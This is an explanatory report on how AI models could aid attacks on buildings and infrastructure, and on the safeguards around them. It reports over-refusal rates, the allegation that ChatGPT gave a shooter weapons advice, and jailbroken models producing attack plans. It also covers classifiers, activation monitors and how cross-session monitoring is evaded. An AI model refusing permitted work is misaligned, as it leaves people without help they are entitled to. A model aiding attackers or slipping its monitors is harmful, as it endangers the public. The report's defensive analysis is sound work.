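Matched requests are the most useful addition an evaluator can make. For each picture, the set should contain a harmless request and a harmful one that call for the same skill. A plan of an invented museum could come with a request for the best route for a wheelchair user, and another from someone who has made clear that they want to steal a painting. The model passes the pair only if it helps the first person and withholds the useful details from the second. Here are some invented results:

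| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered usefully | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Usually tells them apart | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The first two models each have a perfect score in one column, but that doesn't hide their failures elsewhere. The harmless request also shows whether the model can read the plan, so the evaluator doesn't mistake inability for caution.

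Before relying on a test of refusals, an assessor should check that it meets these requirements:

- **The pictures show invented sites.** As with plant diagrams, this avoids exposing a real site or testing the model on a drawing it has already seen.
- **The danger depends on the picture.** The evaluator sends each harmful request without the picture, then with a caption, then with the picture itself. If the first version already gets a harmful answer, the item is a text test.
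- **Harmless and harmful requests share the same picture.** Some pairs should use exactly the same final question and differ only in what the user said earlier, because real users rarely announce a bad purpose in the message that matters.
- **Some conversations are long.** OpenAI's hardest tests for GPT-6 Astra include conversations in which no single message reveals the harmful intent. For pictures, the set should also spread the relevant details over several uploads.
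- **The requests come in several languages.** Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 responded safely 92% of the time on standard text benchmarks but 78% on a test in 18 languages. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 88% and 67%. The questions differed too, so language may not explain the whole gap. A good set translates the same requests, along with the labels in the pictures.
- **Testers repeat requests and adapt.** The report should give the number of requests, the number of attempts and a separate score for physical attack planning, and the evaluator should keep some items secret so that developers can't train on them.
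- **Scorers judge how useful the content is.** Phrases such as "I can't help with that" are a poor guide, as Hussain's surveillance test showed. Scorers should have the correct reading of each picture and record how many of the details that matter the answer gets right. A polite refusal that includes the right route is a failure, and a confident answer that sends the thief to the museum café is a sign that the model misread the plan, not that its safeguards worked.

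## Choosing safeguards for the model and the service around it

Most people use AI models through a company's service, and the company can do more than train the model to refuse. It can set rules, scan conversations, limit or close accounts, and call the police. These measures all act on the same requests, so an assessor should ask what each one catches that the others miss, and how many legitimate users, such as architects and inspectors, it obstructs.

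### What usage policies forbid

A usage policy lists the ways a company forbids people to use its models. Reviewers use it to decide what to look for, and it gives the company grounds for closing an account, but it does not block misuse by itself. The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, an open-weight model.

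| Developer | Infrastructure | Surveillance | Violent planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans damaging or breaching other people's systems or property, and automating high-stakes actions in critical infrastructure without human review | Bans monitoring or profiling people's private information without authorisation, and real-time biometric identification in public | Bans use for terrorism, violence or weapons |
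| Anthropic | Bans helping to destroy or disrupt it, and names power grids and water treatment | Bans tracking people or their property without consent, and building tools to do so | Bans facilitating any violence or intimidation against people, animals or property |
| Google | Bans disrupting other people's infrastructure or services | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | Bans facilitating terrorism, violent extremism or violence |
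| Meta | Bans uses related to operating it that present a risk of death or injury | Bans espionage, and collecting sensitive personal information without legally required consent | Bans planning violence or terrorism |

Anthropic's rules are the most specific on infrastructure and surveillance. Google's infrastructure rule appears beside spam and malware in a list about the security of services, so it may be aimed mainly at computer systems. Meta's wording could apply to both a saboteur and an engineer who uses the model to help run a power station.

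All four companies ban certain purposes, but none bans questions about floor plans. A burglar who words a question as an architect would is breaking the rules, but the question doesn't reveal that. A policy is failing if trained reviewers often disagree about whether the same conversation breaks it. A company can check this by having two reviewers judge the same set of cases.

Anthropic also sets conditions for models that control drones and other machines near people without a human approving each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and something other than the model must enforce limits such as speed and operating area. These conditions should prevent accidents, but an attacker would ignore them.

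The rules can also hinder evaluators. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic bans bypassing its safeguards without prior authorisation. A private researcher who ran covert tests like GAO's would probably break both rules, so an assessor should ask whether the company lets outsiders choose and run their own tests of its service.

### Training the model to withhold only the dangerous part

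Safe completion needs no information about the user and works wherever the model runs. It can also hold up against jailbreaks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, without its other safeguards, on a fixed set of jailbreaks that sought help with severe violence. The model resisted 98.3% of them, compared with 48.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had chosen jailbreaks designed to defeat its earlier models.

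Stricter safeguards also lead to more refusals of harmless requests. On OpenAI's biology tests, Astra handled 99.8% of the most dangerous requests safely, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its rate of needless refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. The extra refusals are probably justified where the risk is biological weapons. They would be harder to justify for floor plans, where harmless questions are far more common and the worst outcome is usually much less severe.

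### Classifiers that examine the picture and the words together

A classifier is a model that sorts content into categories, such as "harmless" and "needs checking". If it receives only the typed question, it can't tell whether the accompanying picture shows a rose bush or alarm wiring. It must either receive the picture too or observe how the main model interprets the question and picture together.

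OpenAI uses several classifiers with GPT-6 Astra:

1. Fast classifiers check whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject.
2. If any of them flags it, a slower model reasons about which part of OpenAI's policy applies and blocks high-risk answers.
3. For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers monitor the numbers that the main model computes internally as it writes. If these suggest a harmful answer, the service pauses the text while a separate check decides whether to continue.

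Activation classifiers are promising for images because the main model's internal numbers reflect both the picture and the words. But OpenAI describes this system as covering biological, chemical and cyber risks, and a question about a museum's alarm might not count as any of these. For violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a broader mix of classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known files. An assessor should ask which monitors cover physical attacks and what results they achieved on requests with pictures.

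A company can improve a separate classifier without retraining the main model, and the classifier may block an answer the model would have given. But it uses computing power and sometimes delays the user. OpenAI also has to train new activation classifiers for every model, so a rushed release could leave them badly tuned.

Tests of the whole service can show how often it allows requests it should refuse and refuses harmless ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 83% of the requests it was meant to refuse, compared with 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra allowed 95% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator could measure the same trade-off for physical security by sending matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests about invented buildings through the public product.

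### Signals gathered across conversations

Someone might upload a museum's floor plan on Monday, ask about its cameras on Thursday and ask a week later how long the police take to arrive. Each request is ordinary, so a classifier that sees one conversation at a time will pass all three. OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers people who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

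OpenAI has a safeguard called *safety context*, which brings together warning signs from separate conversations. In ChatGPT, short safety summaries carry the relevant facts into later conversations. OpenAI reports that its safe-response performance in cases of possible harm to others improved by 52% with GPT-5.5 Instant. This figure is hard to judge without the starting rate, because it could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 91%.

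The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in one could affect a user's later chats, so that a crime novelist keeps getting answers meant for a criminal. The company also has to retain and connect sensitive information about people who have done nothing wrong.

The method fails when the company can't tell that two conversations come from the same person. Apps built on OpenAI's models can send an identifier for each of their users. If an app doesn't, a thousand customers may look like one, and the company may have to limit all of them or none. Somebody can also get a clean record by opening a second account.

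### Why most alerts would be false

Very few people plan attacks, so even an accurate monitor will mostly flag people who aren't planning one. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and over a year its monitor catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The monitor produces 90 true alerts and about a million false ones, so only about one alert in 11,000 is right.

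Further checks help a great deal if they are independent. Each one multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a planner:

new odds = old odds × (share of planners flagged / share of other people flagged)

The odds start at 1 to 10 million. A flag from the monitor multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.001, or 900, to about 1 to 11,000. A second signal, such as a long series of questions about one site, could flag 80% of planners and 1% of other people. Reviewers then read the remaining cases, recognising 90% of the planners and wrongly passing on 1% of the others.

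| After this check | Planners still flagged | Others still flagged | Others per planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 90 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 |
| Second signal | 72 | 10,000 | 140 |
| Human review | 65 | 100 | 1.5 |

The second signal also makes human review practical. At half an hour per case, reviewing a million alerts would take about 300 reviewers a full year, while 10,000 would take about three.

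These results depend heavily on the checks making independent errors. If both automated checks react to violent language, the second will flag many of the same novelists and worried parents as the first. Suppose it flags half of the innocent people the first flagged, instead of 1%. Reviewers then face 500,000 false alerts and, if they are as accurate as before, pass on 5,000 innocent people along with the 65 planners. OpenAI trains Astra's biological safeguards separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests. An assessor should ask for the accuracy when the checks are used together, because multiplying their separate scores may greatly overstate it.

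Every extra check also wrongly clears some real planners. The final list in the example omits 35 of the 100 planners, so a company that acts only on that list will do nothing about them. The company would do better to base its response on how likely a user is to be planning an attack. The model can answer more cautiously after the first alert, and the company can impose serious penalties only after review.

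### Stricter limits for flagged accounts

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to work with an adjustable refusal boundary. Ordinary users get the standard version, but the service can switch accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk to a stricter one. In cybersecurity, the stricter version refuses most of the dual-use requests that the standard one allows. Anthropic can likewise warn suspected violators or limit their use before it considers closing their accounts.

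A false alarm does much less harm here than it would with a ban. In the example above, a million people, or one user in a thousand, would get more cautious answers about a few subjects. Most would never notice, because they would never ask about those subjects.

The users who notice the effect of stricter limits on flagged accounts are likely to be professionals. A locksmith or security consultant routinely asks questions that look suspicious, and may find the assistant getting less useful without knowing why. If many flagged accounts belong to such people, the signals used to flag them are poor. Harmful answers to accounts already under the stricter limits are a more serious failure, because the company had already flagged those accounts.

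### Verified access for professionals

One way to reduce needless refusals is to give verified professionals wider access. OpenAI has access programmes for cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic names two, for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI reports that Astra, with standard safeguards, completed 2.4% of requests to write code that proves a software flaw is exploitable, compared with 92% for users of Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for verified cyber defenders. The programme keeps monitoring in place and doesn't unlock the most dangerous kinds of help.

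A similar programme for physical security would have to verify the building owner's permission as well as the user's profession, since a licensed architect has no special right to study the alarms in a stranger's house. The company could reasonably ask a consultant for evidence of permission before helping to find every gap in a site's camera coverage. But ordinary uses need to work without verification. It would be unreasonable to ask a blind person for such evidence before helping them find the door, and volunteers searching a flooded street would have no time to provide it.

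Attackers also have reason to steal verified accounts. OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts in its threat model and requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security. If a user suddenly starts asking about sites unrelated to their work, someone else may be using the account, or the company may have verified the wrong person.

### Suspension and second accounts

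When OpenAI's reviewers confirm a serious violation, the company aims to revoke access immediately, ban the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, warns that repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account. Someone who loses that account may also lose their email and stored photographs, so a mistake could seriously harm them. Both companies accept appeals, and a high success rate would show that reviewers are too quick to ban.

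Suspending an account stops the service from helping the user further, but the company can no longer see what the user is doing. Someone who is serious may move to a service with weaker monitoring. Leaving the account open under strict limits would let the company keep seeing warning signs, but the service might still give the user some useful help. If the user appears to be planning violence, keeping the account open is hard to defend unless a trained reviewer is watching it and can act quickly.

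### When a company should tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it. Staff discussed calling the police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), but OpenAI didn't call them. Canadian police allege that in February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

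O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had not referred the shooter's account. Reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, because a person may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon and a time. It would have referred the account under the new criteria. O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the shooter's name.

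The monitor and the ban both worked as designed but did not prevent the attack. The model itself may also have failed. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT gave the shooter advice about weapons and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If that is true, earlier safeguards missed chances to help before anyone had to decide whether to contact the police.

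The case for referring more people to the police is that the police can find out things a company can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened someone before, and a ban does nothing about either. *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (The Verge, 2026) reports that seven families have sued OpenAI for negligence over its failure to alert the police.

The main privacy objection to referring users to the police is that people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Some have violent thoughts that they will never act on, and they may stop asking for help if they expect a police visit. A mistaken visit can frighten or endanger an innocent person, and the police record may remain after the mistake is discovered. Referral is even more dangerous in countries where the police pursue dissidents. O'Leary acknowledges the conflict between users' privacy and public safety, but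 OpenAI's critics and defenders can't settle it from one case.

They would need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025. Referring all of them seems an obvious choice in hindsight if there were 20, but with 20,000 the police would have struggled to tell which one mattered. In the worked example, referring everyone after the second signal would send the police to 140 innocent people for each planner, while waiting for human review would cut that to fewer than two. Companies could make this argument much easier to resolve by publishing how many accounts they flag, review and refer, and how many referrals the police consider serious.

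OpenAI now notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This test is sensible if reviewers can infer the risk from a pattern of behaviour, but reviewers who wait for an explicit plan will miss people who keep the details to themselves. A company also needs someone at the police who can act on its warnings, and OpenAI promised Canada a direct contact for this purpose.

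Outsiders still can't fully check how OpenAI handled the case. British Columbia's attorney general says the company refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company has also asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

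### Why open-weight models escape most of these measures

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account to flag or suspend, and no company scans the conversation or can report it to the police. The model starts with the refusals its developer trained into it, but the user can remove them. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can add classifiers and monitor accounts, but these safeguards only protect against attackers who use that company's service.

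In April 2026, US government-funded researchers showed members of Congress AI models whose refusals had been disabled. Nickel (2026) reports in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* that a model with its safeguards refused to plan an attack on a public event, while a modified one gave step-by-step instructions. The demonstration tested only whether the models would answer, not whether the instructions would work or how much they would add to an attacker's abilities.

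People can also run models that handle images locally. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes one that Meta released for this purpose in August 2026. Its Apache 2.0 licence doesn't restrict what people use it for, so not even a usage policy remains as a safeguard.

**Filtering the training data** is one safeguard against users who remove a model's refusals, because removing refusals doesn't restore knowledge the model never had. Filtering should work best for narrow, specialised information, such as how to make a particular weapon. It is much less suited to reading floor plans, because a model learns to help architects and burglars from the same drawings. A user can also supply missing information by uploading a manual.

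**Testing before release** is more useful here, and it must cover what the model can do after users modify it. The evaluator should remove the refusals, retrain the model on relevant tasks and give it suitable tools before measuring uplift. Yu and colleagues' small map-reading model showed how much retraining can add. A developer can also offer the model through a monitored service first and watch how people misuse it. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them, so any weakness found after release will remain in those copies.

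**The marginal risk argument** is that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already download one that is just as good. The argument is persuasive when the two models are equally good at the task in question, which a developer should show by testing both on drawings and photographs instead of relying on general benchmark scores. It is weaker when small improvements add up over several releases.

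Open-weight models also help defenders. A water utility may not want to send its piping diagrams to an AI company, even one with good security. Its engineers can use a local model to search the diagrams for weak points without the files leaving the building.

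## Protecting sites and the information about them

A water company that finds a weak point in its piping diagrams can fix it, and the repair protects the site whichever AI model an attacker uses. Owners and governments can also keep drawings and pictures away from attackers. This is usually cheaper than rebuilding part of a site, but it keeps the information from everyone else too.

### What attackers could learn from public maps

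After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies removed many maps and other geographical data from their websites. Two federal mapping agencies then asked the research organisation RAND how much attackers could really learn from such data. For *Mapping the Risks* (2004), RAND split the work in two. One group of analysts worked out what attackers would need to know for a range of attacks. The other searched more than 5,000 federal websites, found 465 programmes and offices that published geographical information, and picked out 629 datasets that looked likely to be sensitive. The analysts then narrowed these down:

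| Test | Datasets that passed |
|---|---|
| Looked likely to be sensitive | 629 |
| Seemed relevant to an attacker at first glance | 493 |
| Potentially useful, in the judgement of experts on targeting | 36 |
| Also hard to replace from other sources | 4 |

None of the 629 was critical, which would mean that an attack was impossible without it. Agencies had already withdrawn the four in the last row or put them behind passwords. They had also withdrawn 35 others, none of which RAND rated above "low" for significance, so the public had apparently lost access to them for little gain in security. But these ratings were rough expert judgements, and nobody tested what a person could do with the data.

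RAND explained that attackers need two kinds of information. They can choose and locate a target using phone books, road maps and company websites, but to plan an attack they need details of the site's internal layout and current security practices, which are much scarcer in public sources. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), a summary of the study, adds that attackers are more likely to get such details by watching the site, reading trade journals or talking to people who know that type of facility.

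RAND advised agencies to restrict a dataset only after asking whether it is useful to an attacker, whether the attacker could easily get the same information elsewhere, and whether the gain in security would outweigh the loss to everyone else who uses the data. The last question was the hardest because there was no accepted way to measure the value of public access.

### Whether the conclusion survives AI

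RAND's study did not cover the risk that someone might create new information by combining sources, and RAND warned that its results didn't rule this out. In 2004, combining sources took a skilled person a lot of time, but the AI platforms in GAO's covert tests did it within hours.

Rating datasets one at a time can't detect the risk that comes from combining them. RAND rated 205 datasets as probably not useful, but with a small chance of adding to an attacker's general knowledge. Those 205 form about 1.4 million different sets of three. No panel of experts could review them all, but an AI agent could search many of them for ones that matter. About 40% of the datasets that the study rated as having low or medium significance were analytical tools, and many of these brought different kinds of information together for the user, which is a hint that combining information makes it more useful.

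RAND's finding about alternative sources holds up better than its finding about usefulness. If ten websites publish a fact, removing it from one achieves very little, and a model that searches quickly makes the other nine easier to find. The finding about usefulness needs new tests, especially for planning, where RAND relied on information being scarce. A model that can sketch a rough floor plan from photographs may supply some of the layout information that used to be missing.

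An agency could test whether restricting a dataset would help by inventing a site and creating realistic public records about it, scattered across several datasets. An AI agent would answer questions about the site using all the records, then again without that dataset. If its score fell from 60% to 58%, restricting the dataset would do little good. A fall to 30% would be a strong reason to restrict it. The agency should also try removing datasets in groups, because when two of them contain the same vital fact, removing only one doesn't change the score.

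### Building plans, energy data and street pictures

US rules on energy data make a distinction similar to RAND's. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission restricts detailed design information about critical energy infrastructure, but not information that only gives a site's general location. People with a legitimate need can apply for access and usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These restrictions burden researchers, who wait for data and may be unable to publish what they find, and neighbours who want to check whether a project is safe.

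The General Services Administration, which manages many US federal buildings, similarly limits sensitive plans to people who need them for their work. This secrecy can be dangerous if firefighters don't know a building's layout, so the owner can give the fire service a copy of the plans in advance. Private owners who publish plans in rental advertisements can leave out the camera positions, which a tenant doesn't need.

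Google Street View blurs faces and number plates automatically, and will blur a home if a resident asks. Blurring a home does little against a burglar who has already chosen it and can walk past, but it may do more against one who uses a model to compare hundreds of homes remotely. It also hides the front steps from a wheelchair user checking whether they can get in, and the entrance from an ambulance crew checking the address.

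### Limits on satellite images

Governments and companies repeatedly restricted satellite images in 2026, after US and Israeli strikes on Iran began a war on 28 February. The two main US suppliers, Planet and Vantor, delayed or blocked images of the region, according to Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians.

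| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| Early March | Planet delays new images of the Gulf region by four days |
| 11 March | Planet extends the delay to 14 days and covers all of Iran |
| 4 April | Planet withholds images of the region indefinitely |
| July | Planet restores access, and the EU delays some images of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours |
| November | The US government again asks companies to restrict images |

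Columbia Journalism Review describes the first three steps, and SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) describes the return of Planet's images. *EU delays release of Copernicus images over Gulf of Oman* reports that the EU acted at the request of the United States. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that the November request came from fear that Iran could use images to target US troops.

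The war also provided evidence on RAND's question about alternatives. While US companies were withholding their pictures, the *Washington Post* documented damage at 15 US military sites. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) explains that the newspaper used 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against pictures from the EU's public Sentinel-2 satellites. European companies also stepped in to supply images, according to SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*.

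The US restrictions didn't stop Iran from getting satellite images. They may still have protected people, because pictures of damage are taken after a strike, and the *Post*'s work doesn't show whether Iran could get new images quickly enough to target moving troops. A 14-day delay is much less useful for protecting a fixed site, such as a reservoir, than a convoy that may be far away by the time the images are released.

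Limits on satellite images have also made journalists' work harder. When reports emerged in February that a strike had hit a school in Iran, newsrooms could either repeat official statements or investigate for themselves, which in wars and disasters often requires satellite images. Columbro (2026) writes in *Se si spengono i satelliti* that the images available to newspapers have since become fewer and worse. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* points out that a delay turns a picture that might have helped people follow events into a record of what happened yesterday. For a rescue team in a flood, yesterday's picture may show a dry road that is now under water. Governments could reduce these harms by exempting rescue services and newsrooms they have vetted in advance.

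### Guarding a building whose layout is known

An owner who can't keep a layout secret can design the site's protection on the assumption that intruders know it. In the archive example, faster guards restored the security system's effectiveness to 0.72. The owner has other options:

| Change to the archive | Effectiveness against an intruder who knows the layout |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| A stronger door after the second detection point, adding a minute | 0.72 |
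| A better sensor at the first detection point, raising detection from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.72 |
| A stronger door before the first detection point, adding a minute | 0.40 |

The money spent on the last door is wasted, at least by this measure, because extra delay helps only after an alarm has sounded, and the guards don't know anyone is there while the intruder is breaking through that door. The better sensor helps because it gives the guards a reliable early alarm, so it no longer matters that the second alarm comes too late.

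Owners can test the designers' assumption about how long an intruder would take to reach the important room. They can give a trusted person who has never visited the site an hour with the public plans, photographs and an AI model, then time how long that person takes to get there. If the person arrives sooner than the designers assumed, the site's security has depended on intruders not knowing the layout.

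### Drones and the airspace above a site

Fences don't delay drones, and site owners in the United States generally can't bring them down. In May 2026 the FAA (2026), the US aviation regulator, proposed letting owners of critical infrastructure apply for drone flight restrictions over their sites. Congress ordered such a system in 2016, but the rule was still a proposal in late October 2026.

An applicant would have to show why the site needs a restriction and describe the drone activity there. A standard restriction would generally cover the owner's property up to 400 feet, according to *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* (Ryan, 2026). Several kinds of approved operator could still cross if they notified the site, took the shortest practicable time and broadcast Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies the drone. Highly sensitive sites could get a stricter version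 that requires government permission for each outside operator.

The restriction would be a legal one and would not physically stop drones. Its main value is that law-abiding pilots would stay away or announce themselves, which would make the remaining flights more suspicious. Suppose 200 drones a year fly over a chemical works and two of the pilots are planning a crime. If the restriction removes 95% of the innocent flights, about 12 unexplained flights remain, few enough for guards to investigate them all. The chance that any one is hostile rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6.

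The FAA estimates that the restrictions would cost $21 million to $31 million a year, including the government's own reviews, if just over 9,000 sites obtained them. That is roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site. Drone companies worry about losing access for inspections and farming, so the conditions for crossing restricted areas matter.

Powers to stop drones have expanded too, but only for public authorities. The SAFER SKIES Act and an interim rule of July 2026 allow state and local police to disable, seize or destroy drones (Congressional Research Service, *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions*, 2026). Officers must first complete a two-week residential course and establish that there is a credible threat. They must also notify the FAA within five minutes of activating a counter-drone system. They can't use these powers solely to monitor or disrupt people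 exercising their right to free speech. The powers expire at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews them (Federal Communications Commission, 2026).

By 1 July the FBI's training centre had trained only 61 officers, from 46 agencies, to counter drones across the whole country. By 20 June, federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace in US cities hosting the football World Cup, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). Better coordination may help a little. In November the Department of Transportation set up a shared process for federal agencies to evaluate and deploy counter-drone equipment, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

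Private owners can use cameras, radar and microphones to detect drones, but they aren't sure they can legally use equipment that picks up a drone's radio signals. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) asked the government to settle the question. They point out that the FAA's proposal would require sites to receive Remote ID, which is itself a radio signal, and that criminals are the least likely to broadcast it.

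Until the law is clearer, an owner's best response to a suspicious drone is to have staff call the police, look for the pilot and treat the flight as a warning that someone is studying the site. A roof over sensitive equipment also hides it from cameras overhead, however good the model analyzing the images.

### Making a plant safe to lose control of

Guards can't stop an attacker who comes in through the network, so a plant needs separate barriers there. The Monterrey attacker relied on well-known weaknesses, so Dragos recommends standard protections, including network separation and strong authentication.

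**Separating the office and plant networks** prevents someone who breaks into an office computer from going straight on to the pumps. Managers still need readings from the plant, and the server that shares them can become a way in. If managers only need to view the readings, a one-way gateway can send them to the office while physically preventing commands from coming back.

Strong authentication matters most at the few connections that remain. With a second factor, such as a code from a separate device, a guessed password isn't enough to log in. Many old controllers don't support one, so the owner has to put a more modern login in front of them.

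These protections fail if the owner doesn't know about a connection. Brian Proctor, the industrial security specialist quoted on the August controller advisory, told Greig that most users of such controllers don't realise theirs are exposed, because an outside supplier created the exposure. A utility should therefore scan its own internet addresses regularly instead of relying on its network diagram.

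**Monitoring inside the plant network** is meant to catch intruders who get past other defenses. Dragos recommends watching traffic between machines within the control network as well as traffic entering it. Alerts must also promptly reach someone who can act on them. In Monterrey, the model identified the industrial gateway within hours of entering the office network, so a utility that checks its alerts weekly would usually be too late.

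**Engineering** protects the equipment even when all of this fails. Examples include mechanical relief valves, float switches that can cut power to a pump without using the network, and chemical pumps too small to deliver a dangerous dose even at full speed. In the earlier plant example, a model that helped with both hacking and process knowledge raised the chance of damage to 25%, assuming that the plant's protections failed half the time. If they failed only 5% of the time, the chance would be 2.5%. A knowledgeable attacker might look for a kind of damage that no device prevents, so engineers should review the protections as a set.

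Such devices don't keep the service running. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in the August attacks on utilities in 12 US states, intruders changed passwords and temporarily left operators unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities briefly suspended water service or had sewage floods. Operators therefore need gauges they can read on the spot, valves they can turn by hand, and regular practice at running the plant without its computers.

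### Rehearsing an attack on a simulated water plant

Defenders can test these protections by repeating a known attack on a safe copy of their system, a practice called adversary emulation. Rebuilding the attack can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, because the defender usually starts with only a written description of it.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built an agent called ALOHA to do this work, using Anthropic's Claude. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes the process:

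1. A defender describes the attack in plain English.
2. The agent works out the steps and rebuilds the attack, correcting its own errors as it goes.
3. It runs the attack against the target system in an isolated, offline environment.
4. The defenders strengthen whatever failed, and the agent attacks again.

The team tested ALOHA in summer 2025 on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant that PNNL runs for the US government. By PNNL's estimate, the agent rebuilt an attack with more than 100 steps in three hours instead of several weeks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes one run in which a tool the researchers had supplied failed, and the model found another known technique that did the same job.

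The three hours were measured, but the weeks are an estimate, because no human team rebuilt the same attack for comparison. PNNL describes the three hours as the time it took to defend against the attack, whereas Anthropic describes them as the time it took to reconstruct it, which is the more cautious reading. Neither account reports how many weaknesses the exercise exposed or whether the improved defences then held. The exercise used Claude Sonnet 4, which is now well behind the best models, so a repeat with one of those should be faster. Anthropic acknowledges that the same improvements could help attackers.

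The exercise involved text and code, so it is weak evidence about whether a model can review a building's security from its plans. A test of this ability could use drawings of an invented building in which an experienced consultant has planted 20 weaknesses, such as a camera facing a wall. A model, a second consultant, and a third consultant using the model would each review the drawings. The score should count both missed weaknesses and false findings, because a small museum that receives 100 warnings, 85 of them wrong, may ignore the 15 correct ones.

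### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Defenders have several advantages over attackers in using these models. They can give a model complete, up-to-date drawings, while an outsider usually has fragments. They can check its output on site, for example by walking over to see whether a door is really out of view of the cameras. They can also state their purpose openly and apply for verified access, whereas an attacker has to disguise requests, each of which may leave evidence.

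At a well-staffed site these advantages are probably decisive, but defenders still have to fix the weaknesses they find. Suppose a utility takes three weeks to find a faulty controller and 40 weeks to replace it, because it has to secure funding and wait for the next planned shutdown. A model that finds the fault in an afternoon shortens the process by about 7%. If the same model cuts an attacker's preparation from four weeks to a day, the attacker gains far more.

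Small utilities are the most likely to be in this position, because many have old equipment and no security specialist. Loc Truong, who led the ALOHA project, expects small teams to find the tool particularly useful, according to IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries* (2026). That seems right for a small team of security staff, but a waterworks with two operators may have nobody to run the exercise or act on the results.

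Attackers can also choose among sites, which RAND saw as one of their main strengths. If 950 of a country's 1,000 water utilities fix a weakness, those 950 are safer, but an agent that checks all 1,000 can still find the other 50. AI can therefore make an owner's plant safer and still give the government good reason to worry about the country as a whole.

Governments get the most from helping the slowest sites, and the best measures for those sites need little attention afterwards. Taking a controller off the internet or fitting a mechanical valve protects a site even when nobody is reading alerts. After the August attacks, the White House launched a support programme called Project Watershed 250. A fair test of any such programme is how many of the last 50 utilities it reaches, and how quickly.

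## Setting the results that should limit or stop a release

A small utility can take years to fix a weakness that a new model finds in an afternoon. The model's developer can act much sooner by limiting or delaying the release. To do this consistently, the developer needs capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt to the release. It should set them before testing, because pressure to meet a launch date can lead it to excuse worrying results.

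### How a score becomes a decision

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four biology tests to measure whether it could solve laboratory problems, and compared each score with a level based on expert performance.

| Test | Level that raises concern | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
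| Practical know-how | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

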